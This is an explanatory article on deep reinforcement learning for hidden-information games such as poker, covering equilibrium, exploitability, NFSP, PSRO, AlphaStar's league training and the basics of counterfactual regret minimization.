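# Deep reinforcement learning for games with hidden information: how neural self-play approaches equilibrium

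## Hidden information, equilibrium, and why plain self-play can fail

Deep reinforcement learning for games with hidden information is artificial intelligence research on programs that learn to play games such as poker, Stratego or Liar's Dice, in which each player knows something the others do not. Reinforcement learning means learning from trial and reward, and "deep" means that a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers, stores what the program has learned. The program usually trains by playing against itself or one of its earlier versions, which is called self-play. Programs trained this way have surpassed the best human players in chess and Go, where both players see the whole board. When players hide information, self-play can produce a policy that a prepared opponent beats every time. Since 2016, researchers have therefore built training methods around the Nash equilibrium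 from game theory, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

The theory is much older than the programs. Émile Borel and John von Neumann did some of the founding work of game theory to explain bluffing in poker (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017, *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*), and poker has remained the main test bed.

### Game trees, information states and policies

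A game tree lists everything that can happen in a game. At each branching point, either a player or chance (a shuffled deck, a die) picks a branch, and every path ends at a leaf that gives each player a payoff. In a zero-sum game, the payoffs at each leaf add up to zero. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), which describes a software library of games and algorithms for this research, calls a path from the start of the tree a history. A history is the true state of the world, including cards that nobody has shown.

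A player usually does not know the history. An information state is everything one player has seen and done so far, so histories that look the same to that player share one information state. In poker, these histories differ only in the opponent's private cards. In chess, every information state contains a single history. Simultaneous moves can be represented the same way. Lanctot and colleagues turn rock-paper-scissors into a turn-based game by having the first player write a move on paper and lay it face down, so the second player acts at one information state that contains three histories. The standard theory also assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they have seen and done.

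A policy gives the probability of each action at each information state, and a deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. Since a player cannot tell apart the histories inside an information state, the policy must be the same for all of them, which changes how one can compute good play. A chess program can reason backwards from the end of the game, because the value of a position depends only on what may follow it. In poker, the value of calling a bet depends on how often the opponent bets there with a weak hand, and therefore on how the opponent plays other cards elsewhere in the game tree. So in general, one cannot solve part of a hidden-information game's tree by itself.

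### Best responses and exploitability

A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given fixed opponent. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's policy is a best response to the others. If no player can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating, the policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium. Most algorithms reach this approximate form in practice.

Exploitability measures how far a pair of policies is from equilibrium. Each player's gain from deviating is the payoff of a best response to the other player's policy minus the player's current payoff. Both gains are zero at an equilibrium. Some researchers define exploitability as the sum of the two gains, and others as half the sum. If both players always play rock in rock-paper-scissors, each earns 0 and would earn 1 by switching to paper. Each gain is therefore 1, so exploitability is 2 under the first definition and 1 under the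 second.

Papers use "exploitability" for both the sum and half of it. Lanctot and colleagues call the sum NashConv and reserve "exploitability" for the half. Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, and Steinberger, Lerer and Brown (2020), in *DREAM*, call the sum exploitability, although a footnote in the first paper gives one result as the half. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), a report on attempts to reproduce published results, had to convert all the figures to the half before comparing them. As Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, the half is what a best-responding opponent wins per game on average when it plays each seat equally often.

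Measuring exploitability exactly requires computing exact best responses. Once the opponent's policy is fixed, the probability of each hidden history is fixed too, so backward reasoning works again. *NashDreamer* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to query the trained network at every information state of the game, then work through the full tree once for each player. For a game too large for that, Steinberger and colleagues froze the trained policy, trained a second learning program to beat it, and measured how much it won. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better-trained opponent might win more.

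### Kuhn poker: bluffing at exact frequencies

*A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (Harold Kuhn, 1950) reduced poker to a game small enough to solve completely by hand. The deck has three cards, here a jack, a queen and a king. Each player antes one chip and draws one card. Player one then passes or bets one chip. If player one bets, player two calls or folds. If player one passes, player two can also pass, which leads to a showdown, or bet one chip, after which player one calls or folds. The higher card wins the showdown. The game has only 12 information states, six for each player.

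Players should obviously never call with the jack or fold the king. The remaining choices are how often to bluff by betting with the jack and how often to call with the queen, which beats only a bluff. Kuhn found that player two has a single equilibrium policy, while player one has a family of them, indexed by a number α from 0 to 1/3.

| Card | Player one, first move | Player one, facing a bet after passing | Player two, after a pass | Player two, facing a bet |
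|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | bet with probability α | fold | bet with probability 1/3 | fold |
| Queen | pass | call with probability α + 1/3 | pass | call with probability 1/3 |
| King | bet with probability 3α | call | bet | call |

These frequencies make calling and folding equally good for an opponent who holds the queen and faces a bet. When player two is in that position, folding loses 1 chip, while calling wins 2 chips if player one holds the jack and loses 2 if player one holds the king. Player one bets the king three times as often as the jack, so calling yields (2 − 3 × 2)/4 = −1 on average, the same as folding. If player one bluffed less often, player two would always fold the queen, and if player one bluffed more often, player two would always call. By the same reasoning, when player one has passed with the queen and now faces a bet, calling and folding are equally good only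 if player two bets the jack one time in three.

If player two bluffs more or less often than that rate, player one's best response can exploit the mistake. In equilibrium, player one loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand. If player two never bluffs but otherwise keeps the same policy, player one can fold the queen to every bet, always bet the king, and win 1/18 per hand. If player two instead always bets the jack after a pass, player one can pass with the queen and king, call every bet with them, and win 1/6 per hand.

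The right bluffing rate depends on the particular poker game. Kuhn also solved versions with other bet sizes. When the bet is twice the ante, neither player bluffs, player two bets only with the highest card, and the value of the game is zero.

### What goes wrong in plain self-play

Rock-paper-scissors has one equilibrium, in which each move has probability 1/3. A program that starts with rock and repeatedly trains a best response to its latest version will switch to paper, then scissors, then back to rock, and the cycle will repeat. Each version is as exploitable as the first, but a log of wins against the previous version looks like steady progress because every version beats its predecessor in every game. Rudolph and colleagues attribute the general problem with self-play in such games to hidden information, which makes best responses cycle and can leave an ordinary learning algorithm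 with a maximally exploitable policy.

Some algorithms also cannot represent the solution. Q-learning, a classic reinforcement learning method, estimates the value of every action and picks the one with the highest value, so it outputs a single best action at each information state. The solution of rock-paper-scissors or Kuhn poker is a set of probabilities. The random exploration that Q-learning adds during training does not fix this. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors program plays its preferred move except for a fraction ε of the time, when it picks uniformly among all three. An opponent who always plays the counter-move still wins 1 − ε per game on average, which is close to the worst possible result for the program at the usual small values of ε.

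Methods that adjust probabilities directly can represent the equilibrium, but in self-play they tend to circle it or drift away from it.

One possible fix is to use the average policy, which is the mixture of all policies produced during training, instead of the last iterate, which is the policy held at the end. In the cycle above, the last iterate is always a single move, but the average over a full round is one third of each move, which is the equilibrium. This match is partly luck. If rock beats scissors for 2 points instead of 1, the equilibrium becomes one half paper and one quarter each of rock and scissors. Training against the latest opponent still plays each move equally often, so its average is still one third of each, and an opponent who always plays rock wins an average of 1/3 of a point per game against it. Averaging helps only if each new policy responds to the right target,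 and the first neural methods differ mainly in which target they use.

In a game with several moves, playing the average policy means drawing one of the stored policies at random before the game and following it to the end. The average probabilities at an information state must therefore give more weight to policies that are more likely to reach it. If half of player one's policies in Kuhn poker always bet the king and the other half always pass with it, only the second half ever faces a bet after passing with the king, so only their choices count there. A table can hold these weighted sums, but a neural method needs either a second network that imitates the average or a store of old networks. The last iterate needs neither, which is why researchers would like it to converge without averaging.

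### Why equilibrium is the target

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy earns at least its side's value of the game on average, whatever the opponent does. In Kuhn poker, that value is −1/18 per hand for player one and +1/18 for player two. If the players swap seats each hand, these values cancel, so an equilibrium policy does not lose on average against any opponent.

Policies for player one and player two taken from different equilibria also form an equilibrium when paired. If a game with value v to player one has two equilibria, player one's policy from the first earns at least v against any opponent, and player two's policy from the second holds player one to at most v. Together they give player one exactly v, and neither player can improve by changing policy. A learning program therefore doesn't need to guess which equilibrium its opponent is playing, and equilibrium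 policies from separate training runs remain in equilibrium when paired. With more than two players, or when players' interests partly agree, both guarantees fail in general.

The drawback of this guarantee is that an equilibrium policy is not designed to exploit weak play. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors only breaks even on average, while always playing paper wins every game. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker program that learns to exploit weak play, and uses the Kuhn equilibrium with α = 1/3 as one of its test opponents. Most neural methods since 2016 aim for low exploitability instead, and Rudolph and colleagues note that in complex games even a low exploitability above zero tends to be enough to win reliably in practice.

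### Exact solutions for small games

Linear programming, the standard method for optimizing a linear quantity under linear constraints, can find these equilibria exactly. The oldest approach writes the game as a table with a row for each deterministic policy of player one and a column for each of player two. For Kuhn poker, the table has 27 rows and 64 columns, but table size grows exponentially with the number of information states. Leduc poker, a research game with 288 information states, has more than 10^86 deterministic policies, according to Bowling and colleagues.

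The sequence form avoids this explosion. It uses one variable for each sequence of a player's own actions, equal to the product of that player's probabilities along the sequence. In Kuhn poker, the variables for "pass with the queen, then call" and "pass with the queen, then fold" must add up to the variable for "pass with the queen". All the constraints are linear in this way, and the number of sequences grows only in proportion to the size of the game tree. The opponent's best response is also a linear program, which combines with these constraints into a single linear program for the equilibrium. *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) states that computing an equilibrium takes polynomial time in two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall, but is hard with more players or general payoffs.

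By 2005 this method had solved a synthetic poker game with 3.94 million information states. But Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2018) observe in *Solving Large Sequential Games with the Excessive Gap Technique* that the linear program often does not fit in memory, and that when it does, the solver's steps take too long. In *Sparsified Linear Programming for Zero-Sum Equilibrium Finding*, Zhang and Sandholm (2020) extended the method to larger games by factoring the payoff table into two much sparser ones, and solved the closing stages of poker hands exactly.

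Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the rules fix the bet sizes, has 3.19 × 10^14 information states. Johanson (2013) reports in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games* that storing one policy at one byte per action takes 33 terabytes, even after merging strategically identical card combinations. Bowling and colleagues still came close enough to an equilibrium of this game to call it essentially solved, using an iterative algorithm and heavy compression that kept storage under 11 terabytes. In no-limit hold'em, players choose their own bet sizes, and one version has about 10^71 game states by an estimate that Johanson cites, which is too many for a table to hold a policy.

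### The neural parts

A neural network replaces the table with a function that generalizes from the information states it was trained on to new ones. Brown and colleagues used a network with 98,948 adjustable numbers, or parameters, for a game with over a billion information states.

A value network takes an information state as input and outputs one number for each action. In deep Q-networks, the neural version of Q-learning, the number estimates the expected payoff of that action. In other methods it estimates the advantage, which is the action's value minus the policy's average value at that information state. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the squared error between the outputs and results from sampled games.

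A policy network outputs a probability for each legal action. It gives each action a score, the program rules out illegal actions, and the softmax function turns the remaining scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The network can therefore represent a mixture like the one in Kuhn poker, which the highest-value rule cannot.

A replay buffer is a memory of past experience from which training draws random batches. A circular buffer overwrites its oldest entries, so it holds recent play. A reservoir buffer keeps a uniform random sample of all experience so far. Once it is full, each new entry replaces a random old one with a probability that shrinks as the total amount of experience grows. Reservoir buffers suit methods that need the average policy, because early experience must count as much as late experience.

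Policy gradient methods change the policy network directly. After a batch of games, they raise the probability of actions that did better than expected and lower the probability of actions that did worse, in proportion to the estimated advantage. Large updates are risky because the advantage estimates are reliable only for policies close to the one that played the games. The most common of these methods, proximal policy optimization (PPO), removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value in a single update. It usually also includes an entropy bonus, a small reward for keeping the policy random. Rudolph and colleagues summarize these methods as maximizing expected payoff, regularizing the policy and limiting the size of each update.

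### Leduc poker, Flop Hold'em and the unit of measurement

Leduc poker is large enough to be interesting and small enough for exact measurement. Its six-card deck has a jack, queen and king in each of two suits. In the version that Steinberger and colleagues use, each player antes $50 and receives one private card. A betting round follows, with raises of $100. Then one public card is dealt and a second betting round begins, with raises of $200. Each round allows at most two raises. A player whose private card matches the rank of the public card wins. If neither player has a match, the higher card wins, and equal ranks split the pot.

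Flop Hold'em is a shortened form of limit Texas hold'em. Before the deal, one player must put $50 into the pot (the small blind) and the other $100 (the big blind). Each player gets two private cards from a full deck. After a round of betting, the dealer turns up three community cards, the flop, which both players can use. A second round of betting follows, and the best five-card hand wins. Raises are always $100, with at most three per round. The game has over 10^12 positions and over 10^9 information states, far too many for the simple methods that work on Leduc.

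Poker researchers measure win rates and exploitability in milli big blinds per game (mbb/g), or thousandths of the big blind per hand. With a big blind of $100, 1 mbb/g is ten cents a hand. A player who folds every hand at once, against an opponent who never folds, loses $50 in one seat and $100 in the other, an average of 750 mbb/g. According to Brown and colleagues, human professionals lost to the program Polaris in 2007 by about 52 mbb/g. Bowling and colleagues set 1 mbb/g as the threshold for calling limit hold'em essentially solved. Below that threshold, someone who always played the best response, for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, over 70 years, could not show with 95% confidence that the policy falls short of perfect.

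## Learning best responses with neural networks: NFSP and PSRO, 2016 to 2019

Plain self-play cycles in rock-paper-scissors because each new policy responds only to the latest one. Two older algorithms instead compute best responses to a mixture of earlier policies. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player responds to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. In double oracle, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum proposed in 2003, each player responds to the opponent's equilibrium strategy in a small game whose only choices are the policies found so far. Both need exact best responses in every round, which take too much computation in large games. From 2016, researchers used deep reinforcement learning to approximate these best responses, which led to neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), policy-space response oracles (PSRO) and, at the largest scale, the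 StarCraft program AlphaStar.

### The two algorithms on rock-paper-scissors

Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the exact course of fictitious play in this game when both players start with rock and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. In round two, the record holds one rock, so both players choose paper. Paper is still the best answer to one rock and one paper, because it beats rock and draws with paper. Once the record holds one rock and three papers, scissors does better, and both players choose it five times. They then choose rock seven times, paper nine times, and so on through the odd numbers.

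The players keep cycling, but each run changes the average policy less. After m runs, m² rounds have passed, and the latest run took only 2m − 1 of them. After 9 rounds, the average policy is 1/9 rock, 3/9 paper and 5/9 scissors, and an opponent who always plays rock wins an average of 2/9 of a point per game against it. After 900 rounds, the counts are 280, 300 and 320, and that opponent wins only 1/45 of a point. Playing 100 times as many rounds reduces the loss by a factor of ten.

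Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the average policies of fictitious play converge to equilibrium in every finite two-player zero-sum game. This includes the version of rock-paper-scissors in which rock beats scissors for 2 points, where the average policies of plain self-play do not converge to equilibrium.

Double oracle needs fewer steps. If each player's set starts with only rock, the equilibrium of this small game is rock against rock. The best response is paper, so both players add it to their sets. Paper is now better than rock whatever the opponent does, so the new equilibrium is paper against paper, and both players add scissors. The small game is now the full game. Its equilibrium gives each move probability 1/3, no response earns more than zero, and the algorithm stops.

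In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle reaches the exact equilibrium after two additions, while fictitious play only approaches it. But double oracle's intermediate policies, pure rock and then pure paper, are as exploitable as possible, and it had to find every move in the game to finish. Double oracle saves work when an equilibrium needs only a few of the available policies. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) cites evidence that this is true of many games with several moves.

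### Neural fictitious self-play

In a game with several moves, fictitious play needs a lot of computation to find the best response and the average policy. In 2015, Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver used reinforcement learning for the best response and supervised learning, or learning to reproduce recorded examples, for the average policy. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016), Heinrich and Silver used a neural network for each and called the method neural fictitious self-play (NFSP).

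In NFSP, each player has two networks. One is a deep Q-network, which approximates a best response by choosing the action with the highest estimated value, apart from a small and shrinking rate of random exploration. The other represents the player's average policy and is trained to predict the actions that the player's past best responses chose.

Before each game, the agent picks the best response with probability η or the average policy with probability 1 − η, and follows it until the game ends. It stores every step of the game (information state, action, reward, next information state) in a circular buffer used to train the Q-network. If it followed the best response, it also stores the information states and chosen actions in a reservoir buffer used to train the average-policy network. Both networks receive small updates during play.

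The two buffers differ because the two networks need different data. The value of an action depends on how the opponent currently plays, so the Q-network needs recent games. It can learn from games in which the agent followed either policy, because Q-learning estimates an action's value regardless of why the agent chose it. The average-policy network needs the reservoir's even sample of all past best responses. Because the agent follows one policy for a whole game, that sample also weights those responses correctly at each information state.

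The parameter η sets how often each agent plays its best response instead of its average policy. If both agents always played their average policies, they would train against the target that fictitious play prescribes, but they would never record a best response for the average policy to learn from. If they always played best responses, the method would reduce to ordinary Q-learning in self-play. Heinrich and Silver set η to 0.1, so each agent trains against an opponent who plays 90% average policy and 10% best response. Since the average policy is moving towards the best response, this mixture is a short-term forecast of the opponent's average policy. Shamma and Arslan showed in 2005 that responding to such a forecast can stabilize fictitious play if η suits the game. *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) lists a later method built on a similar idea, anticipatory fictitious play, in which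 each player responds to the opponent's record plus the move the opponent would make next.

### What NFSP achieved in poker

In Leduc poker, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06, meaning that a best-responding opponent would win an average of 6% of the usual one-chip ante per hand. Larger networks had lower exploitability. Exact fictitious play, which visits the whole game tree in every iteration, typically needs about 1,000 iterations to reach 0.06.

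Heinrich and Silver also changed parts of the method one at a time. Training diverged when they replaced the average policy's reservoir with a buffer of recent play. With η at 0.5, exploitability stopped improving early. A reservoir that favoured newer examples made the results noisy.

For comparison, Heinrich and Silver trained deep Q-networks (DQN) in self-play on the same game and kept the best of 12 combinations of learning rate, exploration rate and buffer type. The final policy was highly exploitable, as one would expect of a method that always picks a single action. They also set η to 1, which leaves the DQN agents' play unchanged but trains a second network to record their average behaviour. That average did not approach equilibrium either. They attribute the failure to DQN agents playing only their current best guess, so that successive training games are similar and cover few situations,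 whereas NFSP's opponents change slowly. But they tuned NFSP by hand and gave DQN the same values for every setting they did not vary, so the failure of this form of Q-learning does not show that every self-play method must fail.

In limit Texas hold'em, the networks had four hidden layers and received the cards and betting history as 288 numbers, with no hand-made measure of card strength. During training, the average policy rose to a loss of about 50 mbb/g against SmooCT, one of the top three programs in the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition. A "greedy" version, which always took the average policy's most probable action, lost about 20. The final greedy version played all three top programs:

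| Opponent | NFSP's result (mbb/g) |
|---|---|
| escabeche | −52.1 ± 8.5 |
| SmooCT | −17.4 ± 9.0 |
| Hyperborean | −13.6 ± 9.2 |

NFSP lost to all three, but by far less than a player who always folds would. The top half of the competition's programs won up to 50 mbb/g from one another, so NFSP was playing at roughly their level without the expert poker knowledge built into those programs.

These matches are weak evidence of how close the policy is to equilibrium. The theory of fictitious play concerns the average policy, and the greedy version removes the mixing that makes a poker policy hard to exploit. It may lose less than the average policy to these opponents but much more to one trained to beat it. The hold'em runs also used the reservoir that favours newer examples, so the network was not learning a true average of past play.

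### Policy-space response oracles

PSRO is the neural form of double oracle, though its design also covers fictitious play. Lanctot and colleagues start with one policy per player that acts uniformly at random. The program plays every policy of one player against every policy of the other and records the average payoffs in a table. It then treats the table as a one-move game and computes a meta-strategy for each player, which assigns a probability to each of that player's policies. Next, each player trains a new network by reinforcement learning against an opponent policy drawn from the other player's meta-strategy once per game. The new networks join the sets, the program simulates the missing matchups, and the loop repeats. When each player has K policies, adding one to each side requires 2K + 1 new matchups.

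The opponents' networks do not change while the new one trains, so the learner faces a fixed environment and any single-agent reinforcement learning algorithm can train it. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) replaces the learner with a language model that writes the best response as a program people can read.

The rule for computing the meta-strategy determines which algorithm the loop becomes. Putting all the weight on the opponent's newest policy produces the cycling self-play described above. Weighting all policies equally produces fictitious play, and using the equilibrium of the payoff table produces double oracle. *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (2021) uses correlated equilibria instead, for games in which players' interests partly agree.

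Lanctot and colleagues saw drawbacks in both standard rules. Fictitious play gives equal weight to every past policy, however weak, and can keep producing the same response. The equilibrium may give most policies no weight, so the new network never learns what to do against them. They therefore set a minimum probability for every policy. With an exploration rate of 0.4 and ten policies, each gets at least 4%. A rate of 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability in Leduc poker, while 0.1 worked best against fixed, weaker opponents.

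Training one response after another is slow, so the PSRO paper also introduced a parallel version, deep cognitive hierarchies (DCH). It fixes the number of rounds, or levels, in advance and trains them all at the same time. Each level plays against the latest saved copies of the levels below it, which may be slightly out of date.

On Leduc poker, PSRO and DCH reduced exploitability faster than NFSP at first, but then levelled off, and NFSP eventually became less exploitable than either. PSRO and DCH won more against fixed opponents (a random player and two versions of a policy computed by an exact method). Lanctot and colleagues suggest that NFSP reached lower exploitability because its network learns a mixture at each information state, whereas PSRO mixes only once, when it draws a whole policy at the start of the game.

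Kuhn poker shows how this can cause a problem. In equilibrium, player two bluffs with the jack with probability 1/3 and calls with the queen with probability 1/3. Suppose PSRO has found one policy that always bluffs but never calls with the queen, and another that never bluffs but always calls. If it draws the first policy with probability p, it bluffs with probability p and calls with probability 1 − p, so the two probabilities cannot both be 1/3. PSRO needs at least one more policy, even though its two policies already include every action the equilibrium uses at those information states. Larger games have far more information states where this can happen.

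### Joint-policy correlation: overfitting to a training partner

PSRO was also meant to fix a problem with independent reinforcement learning, in which each agent learns while treating the others as part of its environment. Agents that train together this way can come to depend on each other's particular behavior. To measure this, Lanctot and colleagues repeated the same training several times with different random seeds and paired player one from each run with player two from every run. They call the effect joint-policy correlation and define it as the share of average reward lost when agents play with partners from other runs instead of the ones they trained with.

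The main test was laser tag on a grid, where each agent sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. An agent earns a point by hitting the other twice with a light beam, which sends the victim back to a starting position. The victim loses no points, so the game is not zero-sum. The table gives both players' combined reward in independent learning, then the reported losses for independent learning and for DCH with ten levels.

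| Map | Trained together | Trained apart | Loss, independent | Loss, DCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |

The average rewards that Lanctot and colleagues report for small3 imply losses of about 61% and 13% instead, but the pattern is the same. The loss grew as the maps got larger and the agents saw less of them at a time. On small4, DCH with three levels lost 24.6%, and five levels did almost as well as ten. Independent learners lost almost nothing in a game about collecting apples and in another where both agents only had to reach their destinations, presumably because neither task depends much on what the other agent does.

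An agent that has learned to handle only its training partner's habits can perform well throughout training and still do badly against an unfamiliar agent. Training against a mixture of policies greatly reduced this weakness in these experiments, but they measured performance against other trained agents, not against a best response.

### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game in which two players build armies and see only the parts of the map near their own units. At each step, an agent has about 10^26 possible actions. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained by extending these ideas to a large population of agents. The networks first learned from 971,000 recorded games to imitate people, then improved by reinforcement learning in a "league" of current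 agents and saved copies of earlier ones.

The league had twelve learning agents. Three were main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, which trained to beat everyone. They played 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against past players, favoring those hardest to beat, and the rest mainly against old opponents they could no longer beat. Three main exploiters trained to find weaknesses in the current main agents, much like approximate best responses. Six league exploiters looked for strategies to beat the whole league. The program regularly reset the main exploiters, and sometimes the league exploiters, to the imitation policy so that they would find new lines of attack.

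Unlike fictitious play, which weights all past policies equally, this method favors difficult opponents. If an agent beats an opponent in a fraction x of games, the chance of meeting that opponent again is proportional to (1 − x) raised to a fixed power, so an opponent it always beats never comes up. Equal weighting would waste games on such opponents and leave fewer for those that exploit a real weakness. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) reports that fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong agents in StarCraft II.

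Training took 44 days, used 32 of Google's specialized AI chips for each of the twelve agents, and created almost 900 players. In anonymous online games, the final agents reached the top rank, Grandmaster, with all three races and placed above 99.8% of ranked human players. In smaller experiments on one map, plain self-play produced agents with high ratings, but their lowest win rate against their own past versions averaged only 46%, compared with about 70% for methods that also trained against past opponents. Adding both kinds of exploiter to a league of main agents raised the main agents' Elo rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

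Vinyals and colleagues point out that the online games do not measure how well an opponent could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. The game is also too large for anyone to compute an exact best response. The equilibrium computed over the league's saved players put most of its weight on recent ones, which suggests that training was not cycling through the same strategies. However, this equilibrium covers only strategies that some agent in the league had already found.

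### What is proved, and what the neural versions lose

With exact best responses, both older algorithms converge in two-player zero-sum games, but they may do so very slowly. For fictitious play on a payoff table with m rows and n columns, Robinson's argument guarantees only that the distance from equilibrium after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)). For Kuhn poker's 27-by-64 table, halving the guaranteed distance would take 2^89 times as many rounds. In 1959, Samuel Karlin conjectured that the true rate is always t^(−1/2), as in rock-paper-scissors. Daskalakis and Pan refuted this in 2014 for the case where an adversary breaks ties. Wang refuted it without adversarial tie-breaking, using a ten-move game in which the distance shrinks only as t^(−1/3) and no ties occur after the first round.

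Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended this result to every rate of the form t^(−1/k) for whole numbers k of 2 or more, with a proof checked by computer. Their game for k = 8 has 76 moves, and halving the distance to equilibrium takes 256 times as many rounds. So no single rate t^(−c) with c > 0 holds for fictitious play in all zero-sum games. These games were built to be slow, though, and convergence can be much faster in ordinary games, as with the roughly 1,000 iterations needed in Leduc poker.

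Double oracle always finishes, because a finite game has finitely many deterministic policies and every round before the last adds at least one new one. This bound on the number of rounds is of little use, since even Leduc poker has more than 10^86 deterministic policies. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) proves that the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the size of the game's description. In its example, two players each choose a number from 0 to n − 1. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose n − 1.

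Double oracle moves toward the top number by at most one per round. If the highest number found so far is 57, no best response is above 58, because 58 already beats every number found and larger numbers never earn more. Players can enter their numbers in binary, one digit at a time and without seeing the opponent's digits, so a game with k digits has 2^k numbers but only needs states in proportion to k. With 20 digits and random starting numbers, double oracle needs about 350,000 rounds or more on average. Until double oracle reaches the top number, an opponent who knows its policy can win every game.

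The binary game reuses the same state for many different histories, whereas a poker game tree gives each history its own state. For game trees, Zhang and Sandholm proved an exponential bound only for the worst possible choice of starting policies and tie-breaks. They note that in practice, neural versions usually reach strong play within tens or hundreds of rounds. Variants of double oracle that mix actions at each information state are guaranteed to need a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the tree. Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki (2026), in *Virtual Double Oracle*, describe another variant, online double oracle, which updates the meta-strategy while the set of policies is still growing. After T learning rounds, its distance from equilibrium is at most proportional to √(k ln k / T), where k is the larger of the two players' final numbers of policies.

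The neural methods keep the structure of fictitious play and double oracle but lose the guarantees. Rudolph and colleagues note that each step of these algorithms becomes a reinforcement learning problem of its own. For Leduc poker, Lanctot and colleagues trained each new PSRO policy on 25,000 to 250,000 games and stopped after 20 rounds. NFSP avoids separate training runs by updating everything at once, but its Q-network must then learn to respond to an average policy that keeps changing, and it is never required to finish computing a best response.

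Leslie and Collins showed in 2006 that generalized weakened fictitious play still converges when the responses are only approximately best, provided the errors shrink to zero over time. Deep Q-learning doesn't guarantee that they will. To test the effect of errors, Heinrich and Silver added noise to the best responses of exact fictitious play in Leduc poker. More noise gave worse results, but exploitability kept falling at every noise level they tried. When they instead gave each new response a fixed weight in the average, so that old play faded, progress levelled off. *DiffFP* (2025) uses generalized weakened fictitious play to train agents with continuous actions. In the 2025 comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, NFSP and especially PSRO mostly trailed well-tuned policy gradient methods.

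For PSRO, a missed best response does more damage, because double oracle stops when no response improves on the current equilibrium, and a neural learner may fail to find an improvement that exists. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a StarCraft policy that has learned to fight well with ground units. Trying air units clumsily makes its results worse, so ordinary exploration is very unlikely to discover that air units, used well, would win. AlphaStar relied on human games to get past this problem, and in the smaller experiments its rating fell from 1,540 to 149 without them.

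## Counterfactual regret minimization and its first neural form, Deep CFR, 2007 to 2019

Fictitious play and double oracle rely on best responses and can need a huge number of rounds. Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) instead keeps a running score for every action at each information state and gives more probability to actions that would have done better in the past. Its average policy approaches equilibrium at a guaranteed rate, and researchers used it for the main later milestones in computer poker. In 2019, Deep CFR replaced the table of scores with neural networks.

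### Regret matching

A player's regret for an action is how much more the player would have earned by always choosing that action. Suppose a player has faced the same choice between raising, calling and folding many times. Always raising would have earned 6 chips more than the player's actual choices, always calling 3 more, and always folding 4 less. The regrets are then +6, +3 and −4. Regret matching, which Hart and Mas-Colell proposed in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000), ignores actions with negative regret and plays the others with probability proportional to their regret. The player raises with probability 6/(6+3) = 2/3, calls with probability 1/3 and never folds. If no regret is positive, the player usually picks at random.

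Suppose in the next round raising would earn 0, calling 3 and folding −3. The player's mixture earns 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 3 = 1, so the round adds −1, +2 and −4 to the regrets for raising, calling and folding. The new totals are +5, +5 and −8, so the player now raises half the time and calls half the time.

The example also shows why regret stays low. The products of each old positive regret and its change sum to zero, since 6 × (−1) + 3 × 2 = 0. This always happens because regret matching weights the actions by those same regrets. As a result, the sum of the squared positive regrets grows each round by at most the sum of the squared changes. In the example it rises from 45 to 50, while the squared changes add up to 21. If payoffs span a range Δ and there are A actions, the sum of squares after T rounds is at most A × Δ² × T. No single regret can then exceed Δ√(AT), so the average regret per round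 is at most Δ√A/√T, whatever the opponent does.

### From low regret to equilibrium

In a two-player zero-sum game, if both players have low average regret, their average policies are close to equilibrium. Let u(p, q) be player one's expected payoff when players one and two use policies p and q, respectively. Let p̄ and q̄ be their average policies after T rounds, and let ū be player one's average payoff over those rounds.

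Playing a fixed policy p against each of player two's past policies earns the same on average as playing p against q̄, because q̄ is the mixture of those policies. The two average regrets are therefore:

R₁ = max over p of u(p, q̄) − ū

R₂ = ū − min over q of u(p̄, q)

When the two lines are added, ū cancels:

R₁ + R₂ = max over p of u(p, q̄) − min over q of u(p̄, q)

The right-hand side is what player one's best response earns against q̄, minus what player one's average policy earns against a best-responding player two. This is exploitability under the definition that adds both players' gains. If each average regret is at most ε, exploitability is at most 2ε. Regret matching, unlike fictitious play, guarantees that ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so four times as many rounds halve the bound.

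The argument depends on the zero-sum assumption, because ū cancels only if one player's gain is the other's loss. With general payoffs, low regret leads joint play only to a weaker solution, the coarse correlated equilibrium, according to the lecture notes for MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning*.

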